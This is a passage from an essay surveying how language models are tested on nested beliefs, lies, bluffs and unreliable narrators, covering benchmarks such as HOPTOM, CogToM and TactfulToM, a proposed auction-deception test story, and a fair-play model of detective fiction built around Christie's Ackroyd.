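The scores under direct prompting also understate what the models can do when they reason first. With extended thinking, the four models averaged 60.5% on HOPTOM's fourth-order questions and 57.9% on its fifth-order questions. Asking them to reason step by step without extended thinking raised their averages less, to 39.3% and 34.8% on the prose stories.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*. On Hi-ToM, OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest. DeepSeek R1, which always reasons at length, scored 54.9%, while its sister model V3, which doesn't, scored 69.4%. Gong and colleagues found that R1's errors were concentrated in its longest responses and concluded that thinking for too long causes models to make mistakes.

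A simpler possible explanation is the limit on response length, which the researchers set at 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) wherever they could. That is very roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters in English, and R1's errors cluster in that range. Many of those responses may have been wrong because the model reached the limit before giving its answer. This would also explain why one of the researchers' remedies worked. When they stopped a small Qwen3 model after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%.

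The cap may not fully explain R1's score. R1 improved from 54.9% to 69.1% when the researchers removed Hi-ToM's answer choices, and its written reasoning became more orderly. With the choices included, it tended to jump between them, looking for reasons each might be right. Removing them slightly lowered the smaller Qwen3's score when it answered without reasoning. But R1 may also have written less without the choices, so the cap could account for part of its improvement too.

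Gong and colleagues also found that asking V3 to reason step by step raised its score on Hi-ToM from 66.5% to 72.3%. Overall, the evidence favours letting models reason about nested beliefs, with enough room to finish. But even with extended thinking, the strongest models tested on HOPTOM got about four in ten of the deepest questions wrong.

### Reading, choosing evidence and following the steps

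A model can get a nested question wrong because it misreads who saw or heard what, reads the story correctly but answers from the wrong event, or identifies the right rule but misapplies it. You et al. built HOPTRACE, a method for examining these failures separately.

In HOPTRACE, the model reads the story once and writes perspective records like those for Anna's letter. An ordinary program then answers each question by searching the records separately for each prefix.

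| Method | 4th order | 5th order |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 20.0% | 21.9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| Extended thinking | 60.5% | 57.9% |
| HOPTRACE | 70.3% | 81.0% |
| HOPTRACE with extended thinking | 83.2% | 85.8% |

The figures are averages over the same four models. The first row covers prose and dialogue, while the step-by-step and plain HOPTRACE rows cover only prose. With HOPTRACE and no extended thinking, GPT-6 Sol reached 76% at fourth order and 90% at fifth. HOPTRACE used only about 4,200 tokens per story, because one set of records serves all nine questions about a story. Two earlier methods that question the model repeatedly used about 86,000 and 165,000.

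HOPTRACE's scores reflect the model and program together. The program has an unusual advantage because it applies the same rule that You and colleagues used to check their benchmark, so it will agree with the answer key whenever the records are right. On 90 questions from the original ten plots, it scored 100% with correct records and 73.1% with records written by models. The 27-point gap comes from errors in reading the stories, which includes working out who knew about whose access. Accuracy on second-order questions rose only from 62.0% with step-by-step reasoning to 67.0% with HOPTRACE, so bad records can cause errors on shallow questions too.

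When You and colleagues simplified the records to list only who had the information, and not who knew about whom, accuracy fell by 23.5 percentage points. For example, if a record includes that Clara heard Anna's lie but not that Clara was behind a curtain, the model lacks the information it needs to answer questions about Ben's beliefs.

Choosing the right event matters even more. In another version, the program worked backwards from one character's own belief to the next instead of searching again for each part of the chain, and accuracy fell by 39.9 points. This shows that the shortcut is a bad method but not that models use it, and the models' wrong answers are better evidence of what they do. At fourth order, 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen3's matched the correct answer to a shorter version of the question, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks. Interventions inside the two models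 also suggest that they use evidence for the wrong perspective.

To test execution, the researchers kept the records but had the models apply the rules themselves. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well as the program, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell to 29.2% and Gemini 3 Flash to 34.4%. The two stronger models can therefore follow explicit steps reliably, so their poor direct answers must have another cause. The two weaker models also have trouble following the steps.

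Other studies support the distinction between reading facts and tracking beliefs. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tests models at successive stages of training. In one model, Olmo 2 13B, accuracy on the facts of a story improved earlier than accuracy on false beliefs and generally stayed higher.

*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 895 short stories. For each story, a model first lists the facts and each character's beliefs, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs, instead of answering one question. It is then given a reference list and labels each entry in seven ways, such as whether it is true, how deeply nested it is and whether the information is private, shared or public.

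Models listed plain facts more reliably than beliefs. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 61.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and unsupported entries. The best labelling score was 86.0%, but no model scored above 75% on who had access to the information. This weakness is similar to the one HOPTRACE found in models' records.

Bawatneh and colleagues also found models that answered every question about a story correctly but said a character knew about an event that happened while that character was away. In a simple example, Alice moves a ball while Bob is out. A model correctly says that Bob will look in the old place but gets wrong where Bob thinks Alice thinks the ball is. Gemma 3 27B ranked second at listing beliefs but last of nine models at answering ordinary questions about the same stories, which suggests that the two tasks measure different things.

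The listing scores are useful for comparing models, but their absolute values mean little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and GPT-5 judged which entries matched. Replacing GPT-5 with Llama 3.3 70B as judge raised scores by 14 to 19 points but hardly changed the ranking. Llama had agreed with human judges less often than GPT-5 had.

### Noticing that knowledge matters

Asking what somebody thinks prompts the model to consider that person's knowledge. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) left out this hint in *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* In one of their stories, Mark throws a stick into the trees for his dog, Rufus. Deeper in the brush, Rufus stops beside a person who is bleeding and barely conscious. Mark checks the time and calls the dog. The model must predict whether Mark will next look for Rufus or call an ambulance.

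Mark doesn't know about the injured person, so he will look for Rufus. The two people who took the test got 92% of such questions right. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model, got 69%, GPT-5.4 got 61%, and many others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. More reasoning hardly helped, with GPT-5 scoring 57% at its lowest setting and 58% at its highest. Extended thinking helped a lot on HOPTOM. The difference may be that a model that misses the problem can spend its extra reasoning on something irrelevant.

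Yang and colleagues then told the models to pay attention to what the characters knew. Accuracy rose by an average of 14.8 points, and the best model reached 85%. The researchers take this as a sign that models do not understand how people's actions depend on their knowledge. But the improvement suggests that the models often have this ability and don't use it unless told to. The instruction also makes the test easier, though, because one of the two answers always relies on something the character cannot know.

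Storytelling conventions may also partly explain the wrong answers. Writers rarely mention a dying stranger for no reason, so a model that answers by continuing the story might reasonably predict that Mark will find him. The size of the gap between models and humans is also uncertain, because the human baseline comes from two people who answered 50 questions each.

In a second task, models had to spot plot holes in which a character acts on information they could not have. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 68% of stories correctly, compared with 76% for the two people. Yang and colleagues also scored, from 0 to 1, how much the passage a model marked as the mistake overlapped with the actual mistake. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.20. When the researchers highlighted both the mistake and the information behind it, the score rose only to 0.41, so finding the relevant passages was not the main difficulty. When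 they also told the model to consider what the character could know, it scored 0.78. People given the highlights without that instruction scored 0.86.

With the same help, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.80, slightly better than DeepSeek. But every story in that comparison contained a mistake, and Gemini tends to report mistakes even in stories that have none. In the original task, without highlights or reminders, it reported a plot hole in 72% of such stories.

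## How well models follow lies, bluffs and planted beliefs

The questions in Hi-ToM and HOPTOM are about where a character thinks an object is, or where one character thinks another thinks it is. A reader could answer all of them without knowing why anybody lied. Other tests have questions about what the speaker was trying to do.

The best known are the Strange Stories, which the psychologist Francesca Happé published in 1994. *TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025) retells one in which Helen wants a rabbit but her parents give her encyclopaedias. She tells them the present is lovely and just what she wanted. The reader has to say whether this is true and why Helen said it.

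The second question matters because people say untrue things for different reasons. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) includes a story in which Xiao Li is busy with his maths homework when his mother tells him to go to his aunt's that evening. By dinner he has forgotten, and he tells his father that there are no plans, which is false but not a lie. Other Strange Stories involve jokes, sarcasm and selfish lies.

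Happé took correct answers to both questions as a sign of second-order theory of mind. Helen's thought is arguably third order, since she wants her parents to think that she likes the present. But someone could answer both questions correctly knowing only that people are supposed to be polite about presents.

### How a true statement can deceive

The Strange Stories also include a double bluff. In Tong and colleagues' version, the Blue Army captures a Red Army soldier and asks him where his side's tanks are, knowing they are either by the sea or in the mountains. The prisoner truthfully says they are by the sea, and the Blue Army searches the mountains.

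His plan depends on several beliefs:

1. He knows the tanks are by the sea and wants the Blue Army to look elsewhere.
2. He expects the Blue Army to think that he wants to protect the tanks.
3. He therefore expects them to take whatever he says for a lie.
4. If he says "by the sea", they will conclude that he believes the tanks are in the mountains.

The prisoner plants two beliefs in the Blue Army, one about the tanks and one that they have caught him lying. His plan works only if he thinks exactly one step further than they do. If they trusted him or expected a double bluff, they would go to the sea.

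The test asks why the Blue Army went to the mountains and why the prisoner told the truth. Both questions are easier than working out the prisoner's plan. There are only two possible places, so anyone who sees that the army went to the one he didn't name can work out that it didn't believe him. The second question begins by revealing that the tanks are by the sea, and only one of its four answer choices mentions that the Blue Army won't believe the prisoner. A matching story in which the captors trust their prisoner would help show whether a model's answers depend on what the captors believe or just on a learned pattern that prisoners bluff.

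A true statement can also deceive people who believe it. In another story, Mr Zhao has lost a great deal of money and is about to bid for a valuable piece of land. The night before, he invites his rivals to dinner and tells them all about his losses. They feel sorry for him and wrongly assume that he has no chance.

### Scores on short stories

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave the Strange Stories to 50 people and to three models, running each model 15 times. GPT-4 scored higher than the people, GPT-3.5 about the same, and Llama 2 70B lower. The models could have seen the published stories in training, so the researchers also wrote new ones with the same logic. No model did significantly worse on these, so the models probably hadn't just memorised the answers, though they could still have learned what kind of answer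 such stories call for.

In a story from another of their tests, Jill has just bought new curtains, and Lisa tells her they are horrible. The main question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and in every story of this type the correct answer is no. Llama 2 outscored people, but follow-up tests suggested that it tended to assume characters didn't know things. GPT-4 scored below people, usually because it answered that the story didn't give enough information. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the character knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every question right. A test of deception therefore needs some characters who do know the truth, and a clear rule about when "the story doesn't say" is an acceptable answer.

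CogToM is much larger, with 8,513 questions of 46 types. Tong and colleagues gave it to 22 models, which had to answer without showing any reasoning. The best, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80% overall. Most models scored between 80% and 95% on the category that includes lies, white lies, sarcasm and jokes. Scores varied much more in the beliefs category, which includes the double bluffs. GPT-5.1's score may be too high because it wrote many of the questions and suggested their answers, which people then checked.

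Some of the questions also ask for a motive that is already given in the story. In one story, Nick finds James's painting and throws it out, thinking nobody wants it. Ella knows whose it is but doesn't tell him, because she doesn't want James's paintings to be more popular than hers. The question asks what Ella's intention could be, and the answer is jealousy, so a model only has to name the motive it has just read. The researchers call this type of story "Accomplice", but Nick and Ella have no plan together.

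More complicated situations are harder to turn into questions with one right answer. In a story about flattery, Xiaofang praises a designer's work in public after complaining about it in private, and Xiaoyu knows what Xiaofang really thinks. One question is whether Xiaoyu will think the designer has seen through the praise. Two people who answered independently agreed on only 66% of the flattery questions, compared with all of the double-bluff questions.

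In *CoMMET*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on stories told in stages, with questions after each stage. In one story, Leo asks his mother for a red toy car, then shouts that he wants a blue robot instead, but she doesn't hear him. The shop has run out of the car, so she buys the robot and tells Leo that the toy he asked for was sold out. Leo thinks he isn't getting the robot. The questions include why his mother said that and why Leo is surprised when he opens the bag.

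A story counted as correct only if every answer was right. On stories that didn't need pictures, Claude Opus 4.7 got 93% right, GPT-5.4 got 87% and people got 76%. On the harder type that includes Leo's story, the scores were 57%, 48% and 25%. Claude's score on that type fell to 29% when the researchers added illustrations, so these figures are not very stable. Leo's mother is sincere but gives him a false belief. Stories like this would make good controls in a test of deception, because a model that treats every false belief as the result of a lie would get them wrong.

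### Thinking one step ahead

A double bluffer has to judge how deeply the other side will reason. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tested a related ability using games instead of stories. People and models played 40-round matches of a version of rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents. One kind of opponent didn't reason about the player's thinking, and the others did so one or two levels deep. The best strategy was to think one level deeper than the opponent.

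GPT-5 outscored people against all three opponents. As the opponents became more sophisticated, GPT-5 did better, people did slightly worse, and a DeepSeek model did much worse.

In the second game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. GPT-5 did about as well as people. GPT-4.1 did much worse, but matched people when prompted to predict the employer's choice first. Yang and colleagues saw a similar improvement when they told models to pay attention to what the characters knew.

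The models had an important advantage in that they could see the results of the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them. People also had only three seconds to choose in rock-paper-scissors, and the models had no time limit. GPT-5 may also have won partly by spotting patterns in its opponents' moves. Nobody speaks in these games, so there are no lies to detect. The results suggest that GPT-5 can adjust to how deeply an opponent reasons when it has a record of that opponent's behaviour, whereas the prisoner has no such record and gets only one chance.

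### Who knows about a white lie

Liu and colleagues' own benchmark has 100 conversations in which somebody tells a white lie. GPT-4o wrote the conversations from plots devised by the researchers. Characters leave and come back, so they hear different things:

| Role | Knows the truth | Knows what the lie is | Knows the reason for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accomplice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
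| Observer | Yes | No | No |
| Target | No | Yes, but believes it | No |

The questions cover whether the liar's statement is true, why the liar made it, who could have told the same white lie and who knows enough to detect it. People scored above 85% on every type of question, but only 12 took part, and they were tested on 15 of the conversations. No model reached 50% when it had to both recognise the statement as false and choose the right reason for it. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

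Models did especially badly when asked to list everyone who could detect the lie. Liu and colleagues divide the conversations into three levels, according to how clearly they reveal the truth. Across the levels, GPT-4o got between 4% and 9% of these questions right, and DeepSeek-V3 got between 19% and 39%. Both did much better on questions about what one character believes about another's beliefs. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models can track beliefs but fail to apply them. DeepSeek did best on the listing questions when the conversation never revealed the truth, but this could easily be chance, since the percentages suggest that it got 9 out of 23 right there and 9 out of 34 when the truth was clear.

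When nobody contradicts a lie, a model has to infer from the speaker's motive that the statement is false. DeepSeek-V3 recognised 79% of the false statements when the conversation clearly revealed the truth, and 35% when it did not. In one plot, someone turns down an invitation by claiming to have a reservation that evening. At the hardest level, the conversation reveals that they want to decline politely but not whether the reservation exists. They probably made it up, but someone who wants to decline may also have a real reservation. Some of the models' mistakes at this level may come from the same caution that lowered GPT-4's score on the curtains.

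Models also had trouble explaining lies in their own words. DeepSeek-V3 chose the right motive from a list 75% of the time, but only 26% to 36% of its free answers counted as correct, depending on the scoring method. All three methods matched each answer to the closest option on the list. The researchers had written wrong options that shared words with the story, so a good explanation in unusual words could have been matched to one of them. The drop is probably real, but these possible mismatches make its size uncertain.

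The models did much better on well-known lies, such as telling a child that Santa is real. They can identify this claim as false without following the conversation.

### Characters in novels

A reader who knows a character's past has more information than one who sees a single scene. In *The Essence of Contextual Understanding in Theory of Mind*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) used notes that readers had left in reading apps to write 1,035 questions about the beliefs, intentions, emotions and desires of characters in classic novels.

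Eight people who had doctorates or were working towards them took part in a test of how much knowing the book helps. Each of 150 questions had four possible answers and went to one person who had read the book and one who had not. Both answered first with a short passage and then with about 2,000 tokens of surrounding text.

| Who answered | Short passage | With surrounding text |
|---|---|---|
| People who had read the book | 59.3% | 62.0% |
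| People who had not | 41.3% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o | 47.3% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 51.3% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 54.0% | 48.7% |

Knowing the book helped most when the answer wasn't in the passage. On 104 such questions, asked with the surrounding text, people who had read the book got 61% right and those who hadn't got 40%. The three models scored 38% to 40%.

With only the short passage, R1 answered just eight fewer questions correctly than the people who had read the book. The models had probably seen these novels and reviews of them in training, so they weren't really new to the books. In 76 of the 100 examples of R1's reasoning that the researchers checked, R1 began by recalling the character's background or earlier events. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models may have relied on these memories, which could explain why extra text didn't help them.

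Even the people who had read the books got nearly four in ten questions wrong. This may be partly because the answers come from individual readers' interpretations. When two people checked a sample of 100 notes from four of the books, they judged 80 accurate and 13 open to interpretation.

The questions cover characters' states of mind in general, so the scores don't measure how well anyone follows a scheme. *EvolvTrip* (2025) draws on 20 literary works, including *Othello* and *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, which should provide more deception. But it splits them into short plot passages averaging about 2.5 characters each, and anyone testing a model on *Othello* has to assume the model already knows the ending.

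Kramer, Baur and Reinhardt propose, only half seriously, a test in which an AI watches a 90-minute episode of the German crime drama *Tatort*, then explains what the characters believe and want and who committed the crime. This is closer to what an audience does with a story about deception, since the culprit is usually lying to everyone. The model also couldn't have read about the episode if it watched on the night of the first broadcast.

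### What short stories leave out

The prisoner's deception takes one sentence, but schemes in fiction often take several steps, with one victim's mistake setting up the next. Helpers in fiction may also know only part of the plan, as Roderigo does in *Othello*, whereas the accomplices in TactfulToM know everything the liar knows.

Victims of deception in fiction also change their minds, but neither Hi-ToM nor the prisoner story has a character who believes a lie at first and later starts to doubt it. In Hi-ToM, fixed rules determine who believes a deceptive message, and in the prisoner story, the Blue Army distrusts its prisoner from the start. The prisoner story also has no deceiver who is fooled in turn, as the fox who invited a rooster to breakfast was.

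Longer stories wouldn't necessarily fix this. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) describes tests on stories of 100 events. Adding more characters made almost no difference to how well GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 answered questions about one character's beliefs. What matters is how the characters' plans affect one another, and a short story can test that too:

1. Last year Ruben outbid Ida for an old map. On Saturday an auctioneer will sell another map by the same maker in the harbour hall.
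2. Ida tells her nephew Tom that the auctioneer has cancelled the sale and that she is planning a surprise party for Ruben at the castle. She asks Tom to tell Ruben that the sale has moved there. She has not planned a party.
3. Tom gives Ruben the message, and Ruben writes "castle" in his diary.
4. On Friday Ruben sees porters carrying the auctioneer's desk into the harbour hall. He knows that Tom tells his aunt everything. He rings Tom and promises to be at the castle in good time.
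5. Tom tells Ida, and she gives back half the money she had borrowed for the bidding.

Tom is an accomplice who knows that his message is false but is wrong about its purpose and thinks there is no sale. Ruben begins as Ida's victim and then deceives her.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1. After event 3, where does Ruben think the sale will be? | At the castle |
| 2. Why did Tom tell him that? | To get him to a party |
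| 3. Why did Ida ask Tom to say it? | To keep Ruben away from the sale |
| 4. After event 4, where does Ruben think the sale will be? | In the harbour hall |
| 5. Why does he promise to be at the castle? | So that Ida will hear of it and think he is still fooled |
| 6. After event 5, where does Ida think Ruben thinks the sale will be? | At the castle |
| 7. Why does Ida give back the money? | She no longer expects to bid against Ruben |
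| 8. Does Ruben think Tom meant to mislead him? | The story doesn't say |

The most obvious shortcuts fail on Question 6, because the facts, Ida's own belief and Ruben's belief all lead to the same wrong answer, "the harbour hall". Question 7 doesn't mention beliefs, so the model has to infer that Ida's belief about Ruben explains what she does.

The main controls are versions of the story with one change each:

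| Change | What should happen to the answers |
|---|---|
| Ruben stays at home on Friday but still rings Tom | He still expects the sale to be at the castle, and he means his promise |
| Ida tells Tom her real plan | Tom's purpose is now to keep Ruben away from the sale |
| Ida sees Ruben watching the porters, and keeps the money | She knows that he expects the sale in the harbour hall, but he still hopes to fool her |
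| Ida has misread a notice and asks Tom to pass on the news (the story stops after event 3) | Ruben has the same false belief, but nobody is trying to deceive him |

The first control matters most. Folk tales often feature a schemer who falls for somebody else's trick, so a model could guess that Ruben is deceiving Ida without noticing the porters. That guess would be wrong in the control. A model should get credit for a question only if it answers correctly in every version where the question applies.

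Another version could say outright that Ida wants Ruben to miss the sale. A sharp rise in scores on question 3 would mean that many of the models can repeat a motive but not infer one. Plain questions about who spoke to whom and what Ruben saw would help identify models that had lost track of the plot.

The model should answer each question before it sees the next event, as in CoMMET, so that later events can't reveal the answer. It should also explain motives in its own words before seeing any answer choices, and people should judge the explanations. To measure suspicion, researchers could ask the model how likely Ruben thinks it is that the sale will be at the castle. The estimate should drop when he sees the porters, and drop less if he only overhears a stranger mention the harbour hall.

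One story would prove little, and publishing it would let future models train on it. Researchers would need dozens of stories with different plots, because models could easily learn the pattern if only the names changed. They would also need a human baseline that meets the conditions described earlier.

Even so, the narrator makes this test easier by revealing that Ida has not planned a party. Without that sentence, readers would have no direct evidence that she is lying to Tom and might believe her themselves.

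## Stories that mislead their own reader

The narrator of Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* (1926) is Dr James Sheppard, a village doctor who helps the detective Hercule Poirot find out who stabbed Sheppard's rich neighbour, Roger Ackroyd. Near the end, Poirot reveals that Sheppard is the murderer. Sheppard had been blackmailing a widow, and Ackroyd was about to read a letter in which she named him. Readers who trusted Sheppard have held a false belief for almost the whole book. Until Poirot speaks, no character corrects them, and the book has no helpful sentence like the one about Ida's party.

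### What Dr Sheppard leaves out

Sheppard manages this while telling the reader very little that is false. On the night of the murder, he is alone with Ackroyd in the study. He writes that the letter arrived at twenty minutes to nine and that he left ten minutes later, with the letter still unread. He adds that he paused at the door, "wondering if there was anything I had left undone". All of this is true, but he doesn't mention that he killed Ackroyd during those ten minutes. Maxi's remark about the spoon works in the same way.

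When Sheppard does lie, he usually lies to other characters. Later that evening his telephone rings, and he tells his sister that Ackroyd's butler has called to say Ackroyd has been found murdered. The caller was actually a patient whom Sheppard had asked to ring him. As narrator, Sheppard reports his own words accurately, so readers believe the lie along with his sister.

Sheppard also has a false alibi. Forty minutes after he leaves the house, Ackroyd's secretary hears Ackroyd's voice through the study door. The voice is a recording, played by a dictaphone that Sheppard set to start after he left. The telephone call gives him an excuse to hurry back. While the butler is away ringing the police, Sheppard puts the machine in his bag and pushes back the chair that hid it. He tells the reader only that he "did what little had to be done".

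Wagner, Keydar and Abend (2026), in *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative*, use the novel to show how the same clue can support two readings:

| Clue | Before the revelation | After it |
|---|---|---|
| The voice in the study | Ackroyd was alive after Sheppard left | Sheppard needed people to think so |
| The telephone call | Somebody else raised the alarm | Sheppard needed a reason to return |
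| The moved chair | A detail that only Poirot cares about | It hid the recording machine |
| The secret marriage of Ackroyd's stepson, who has vanished | The stepson had a motive | He had an innocent reason to hide |

Readers of detective stories have another reason to trust Sheppard. He assists the detective and narrates the case, as Dr Watson does in the Sherlock Holmes stories and Captain Hastings does in other Poirot stories. Watson and Hastings are honest but understand less than the detective.

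Vera Tobin, a cognitive scientist who studies plot twists, explains their success partly by the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty people have in setting aside what they know when they imagine the thoughts of someone who lacks that knowledge. In her book *Elements of Surprise* (2018), she connects this with a tendency to forget where information came from. Halfway through the novel, a reader may feel sure that Ackroyd was alive at half past nine and forget that the secretary only heard a voice through a door. After the revelation, the curse of knowledge makes the clues look more obvious than they were, because readers find it hard to imagine not knowing the answer.

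### Liars and honest mistakes

The critic Wayne Booth introduced the term "unreliable narrator" in 1961 for narrators who don't speak or act in accordance with the norms of the work. Álvarez-Amorós (2021), in *Revisiting 'Third-Person' Narrative Unreliability*, restates unreliability as discrepancies between the narrator's account and the author's unspoken version, which can concern facts, values or both.

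A narrator can create such a discrepancy without lying. If Maxi tells his own story before he learns that his mother has moved the chocolate, he will say, sincerely but wrongly, that it is in the cupboard. Booth wrote that unreliability is not ordinarily a matter of lying. He thought that unreliable narrators are usually mistaken, or believe they have qualities the author denies them. But he acknowledged that some modern novelists had made good use of narrators who deceive on purpose. Brei, Henry and colleagues (2025) therefore overstate his position in *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* when they take him to rule out conscious liars altogether.

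James Phelan later produced a more detailed classification, which Shen (2011) summarises in a handbook article. A narrator can fail on any of three subjects, either by getting it wrong or by giving the reader too little:

| Subject | Gets it wrong | Gives too little |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Misreporting | Underreporting |
| Knowledge and perception | Misinterpreting | Underinterpreting |
| Values | Misevaluating | Underevaluating |

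Sheppard mostly underreports, and so does a witness who has forgotten ten minutes of the evening. They fall under the same type because these types describe what is wrong with an account, not why. To tell the two apart, readers have to ask what the narrator knew and what he wanted them to think.

Once readers discover Maxi's error, they can correct it and still trust him about everything he saw for himself. But after Poirot exposes Sheppard, they have to reconsider everything Sheppard had a motive to distort, including much of what he did see.

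### The gullible reader and the brilliant reader

Writers of detective stories have long talked about "fair play", meaning that a story should give a careful reader enough clues to solve it but still be a challenge. Wagner and his co-authors turned this idea into a mathematical model in which a reader gives each suspect a probability after every paragraph.

They define several ideal readers. The gullible reader takes clues at face value, as Watson does, and may follow one striking clue while ignoring the rest. The brilliant reader draws the best possible conclusion from the same clues, as Poirot does. The know-it-all reader also knows everything about how the writer produces stories, but not which ending the writer will choose. For example, Charles Dickens died before he finished *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*, and even a know-it-all reader could say only how likely each ending was.

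A reader's score at any point depends on how far the reader's probabilities are from the know-it-all's. The formula is the cross-entropy, where *p*\*(*y*) is the probability that the know-it-all gives to suspect *y* and *p*(*y*) is the probability that the reader gives:

*H* = −Σ *p*\*(*y*) log *p*(*y*)

Suppose there are four suspects, and the know-it-all is already certain that Sheppard is guilty. With base-2 logarithms, the score is then the number of times you have to halve 1 to reach the probability the reader gives to Sheppard being guilty. A higher score means the reader is further from the truth.

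| Reader | Probability for Sheppard | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, before the first clue | 1/4 | 2 |
| Gullible reader, just before the revelation | 1/16 | 4 |
| Brilliant reader, just before the revelation | 1/2 | 1 |

The gullible reader is now 2 points worse off than somebody who knows nothing. Wagner and his colleagues call this strong surprise, in contrast to weak surprise, where the reader is still about as ignorant as at the start. The clues have brought the brilliant reader 1 point closer to the truth, and this is their "clue effectiveness". The gap between the two readers is 3 points. The main result is that:

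strong surprise + clue effectiveness ≤ gap between the readers

In this example, the surprise is 2 and the clue effectiveness is 1, so the gap between the readers is 3. Suppose Christie adds a clue that makes the brilliant reader certain. Clue effectiveness rises to 2, so the gap must widen to 4 to keep the surprise at 2. If the gullible reader also notices the clue and raises Sheppard's probability to 1/8, the surprise drops to 1. Someone who reasons as well as the brilliant reader leaves no gap, so a story with sound clues can't strongly surprise them.

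The result follows almost directly from the definitions, so it isn't a discovery about readers. Surprise measures how far the gullible reader has moved away from the truth, clue effectiveness measures how far the brilliant reader has moved towards it, and the gap is the sum of the two. (The formula has "≤" because Wagner and his colleagues treat surprise as a threshold that the reader has to exceed. They also average over all the stories a writer might produce.) The theorem is useful because it shows that a single score for surprise, or for how well the clues fit together, can't identify a good mystery.

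It also exposes a problem with an earlier model of suspense by the economists Jeffrey Ely, Alexander Frankel and Emir Kamenica. They assumed that readers' beliefs are right on average, so their model can't account for readers who are misled the way Christie's are.

Another consequence is that long mysteries should be harder to write. As useful clues accumulate, the writer has to either mislead the gullible reader more and more or hold clues back and stall the plot.

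A real person reasons much like the gullible reader until the revelation, then goes back over the clues and sees them much as the brilliant reader did. Wagner and his colleagues call this improvement the hindsight gap. They assume that in a well-made story the revelation explains the clues completely.

That assumption is hard to check by asking readers, because the curse of knowledge can make even a badly prepared ending look inevitable. Wagner and his colleagues call this "faux fair play". They also cite the critic Marty Roth, who considers all fair play an illusion because the writer has fixed the answer in advance. Roth's objection seems too strong, since a crossword can be fair even though its setter has fixed the answers. Faux fair play is a more serious problem and a good reason to record what readers believe before they reach the ending.

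### Poirot, Holmes and mysteries written by models

For real stories, Wagner and his colleagues replaced the distances with a simpler measure, the share of paragraphs at which a reader's main suspect is the real culprit. They had OpenAI's o3-mini play the gullible reader, instructing it to treat the events as real, ignore the writer's interests and look for the most likely truth, however boring. The surprise score is the share of paragraphs at which o3-mini was wrong.

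Twenty people also read some of the stories a paragraph at a time, choosing among four suspects after each paragraph. The human fair-play score is their accuracy minus the gullible reader's. The stories were short ones from *Poirot Investigates* and *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, so they did not include *Ackroyd*.

| Measure | Poirot | Holmes |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise of the simulated gullible reader | 0.642 (10 stories) | 0.342 (9 stories) |
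| Accuracy of the human readers | 0.661 (5 stories) | 0.751 (6 stories) |
| Human fair-play score | 0.325 | 0.067 |
| Readers' own rating of fairness, from 1 to 5 | 4.03 | 3.85 |

This agrees with the usual view that Christie hides the culprit better and that Conan Doyle cares more about how the crime happened. Under the researchers' criterion, three of the six Holmes stories count as *deus ex machina*, meaning that the ending has nothing to do with the clues, but that label looks wrong. The culprit was more likely obvious, since people picked the right one in the Holmes stories three-quarters of the time and the gullible reader did nearly as well.

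Some of the answer keys are also questionable. In "The Man with the Twisted Lip", the correct answer is the beggar Hugh Boone, but one of the wrong answers, the missing gentleman Neville St Clair, is the same man. People did worse than the gullible reader on this story, and Wagner and his colleagues suggest that people expected a twist and dismissed the obvious suspect. But anyone who worked out the twist could reasonably have chosen St Clair. "The Disappearance of Mr Davenheim" has the same fault, because Billy Kellett, one of the wrong answers, is Davenheim in disguise. People read only 11 real stories, so two flawed keys could shift the averages considerably.

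The model playing the gullible reader was probably also trained on these stories, or on text about them. Even when told to be naive, it may favour a culprit it remembers. That would lower the surprise scores, perhaps more for the most famous stories. With so few stories, the size of the difference between Christie and Conan Doyle is very uncertain.

Wagner and his colleagues also had 13 models write mysteries of 25 paragraphs each. In the prompts, they named the culprit and an innocent suspect, and told the models to scatter clues that would make sense in retrospect. Here they could approximate the all-knowing reader by having the same model continue each story several times from various points and counting how often each character turned out to be guilty.

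In six of the ten stories by Llama 3.3 70B and four of the ten by GPT-4o, this well-informed reader had practically no advantage over the gullible one. Newer models were not consistently better. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.485, the later Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.230, and the much older Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.491, where a higher score means a larger advantage. Some models also repeated themselves. Gemini 1.5 Pro named the culprit Blackwood in nine out of ten stories, so a reader who had seen a few of them could identify the culprit without using the clues.

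People liked the model-written stories much less:

| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Model-written | Christie and Conan Doyle |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 3.44 | 3.32 |
| Fairness | 2.77 | 3.91 |
| Coherence | 2.99 | 4.39 |
| Enjoyment | 2.65 | 4.21 |

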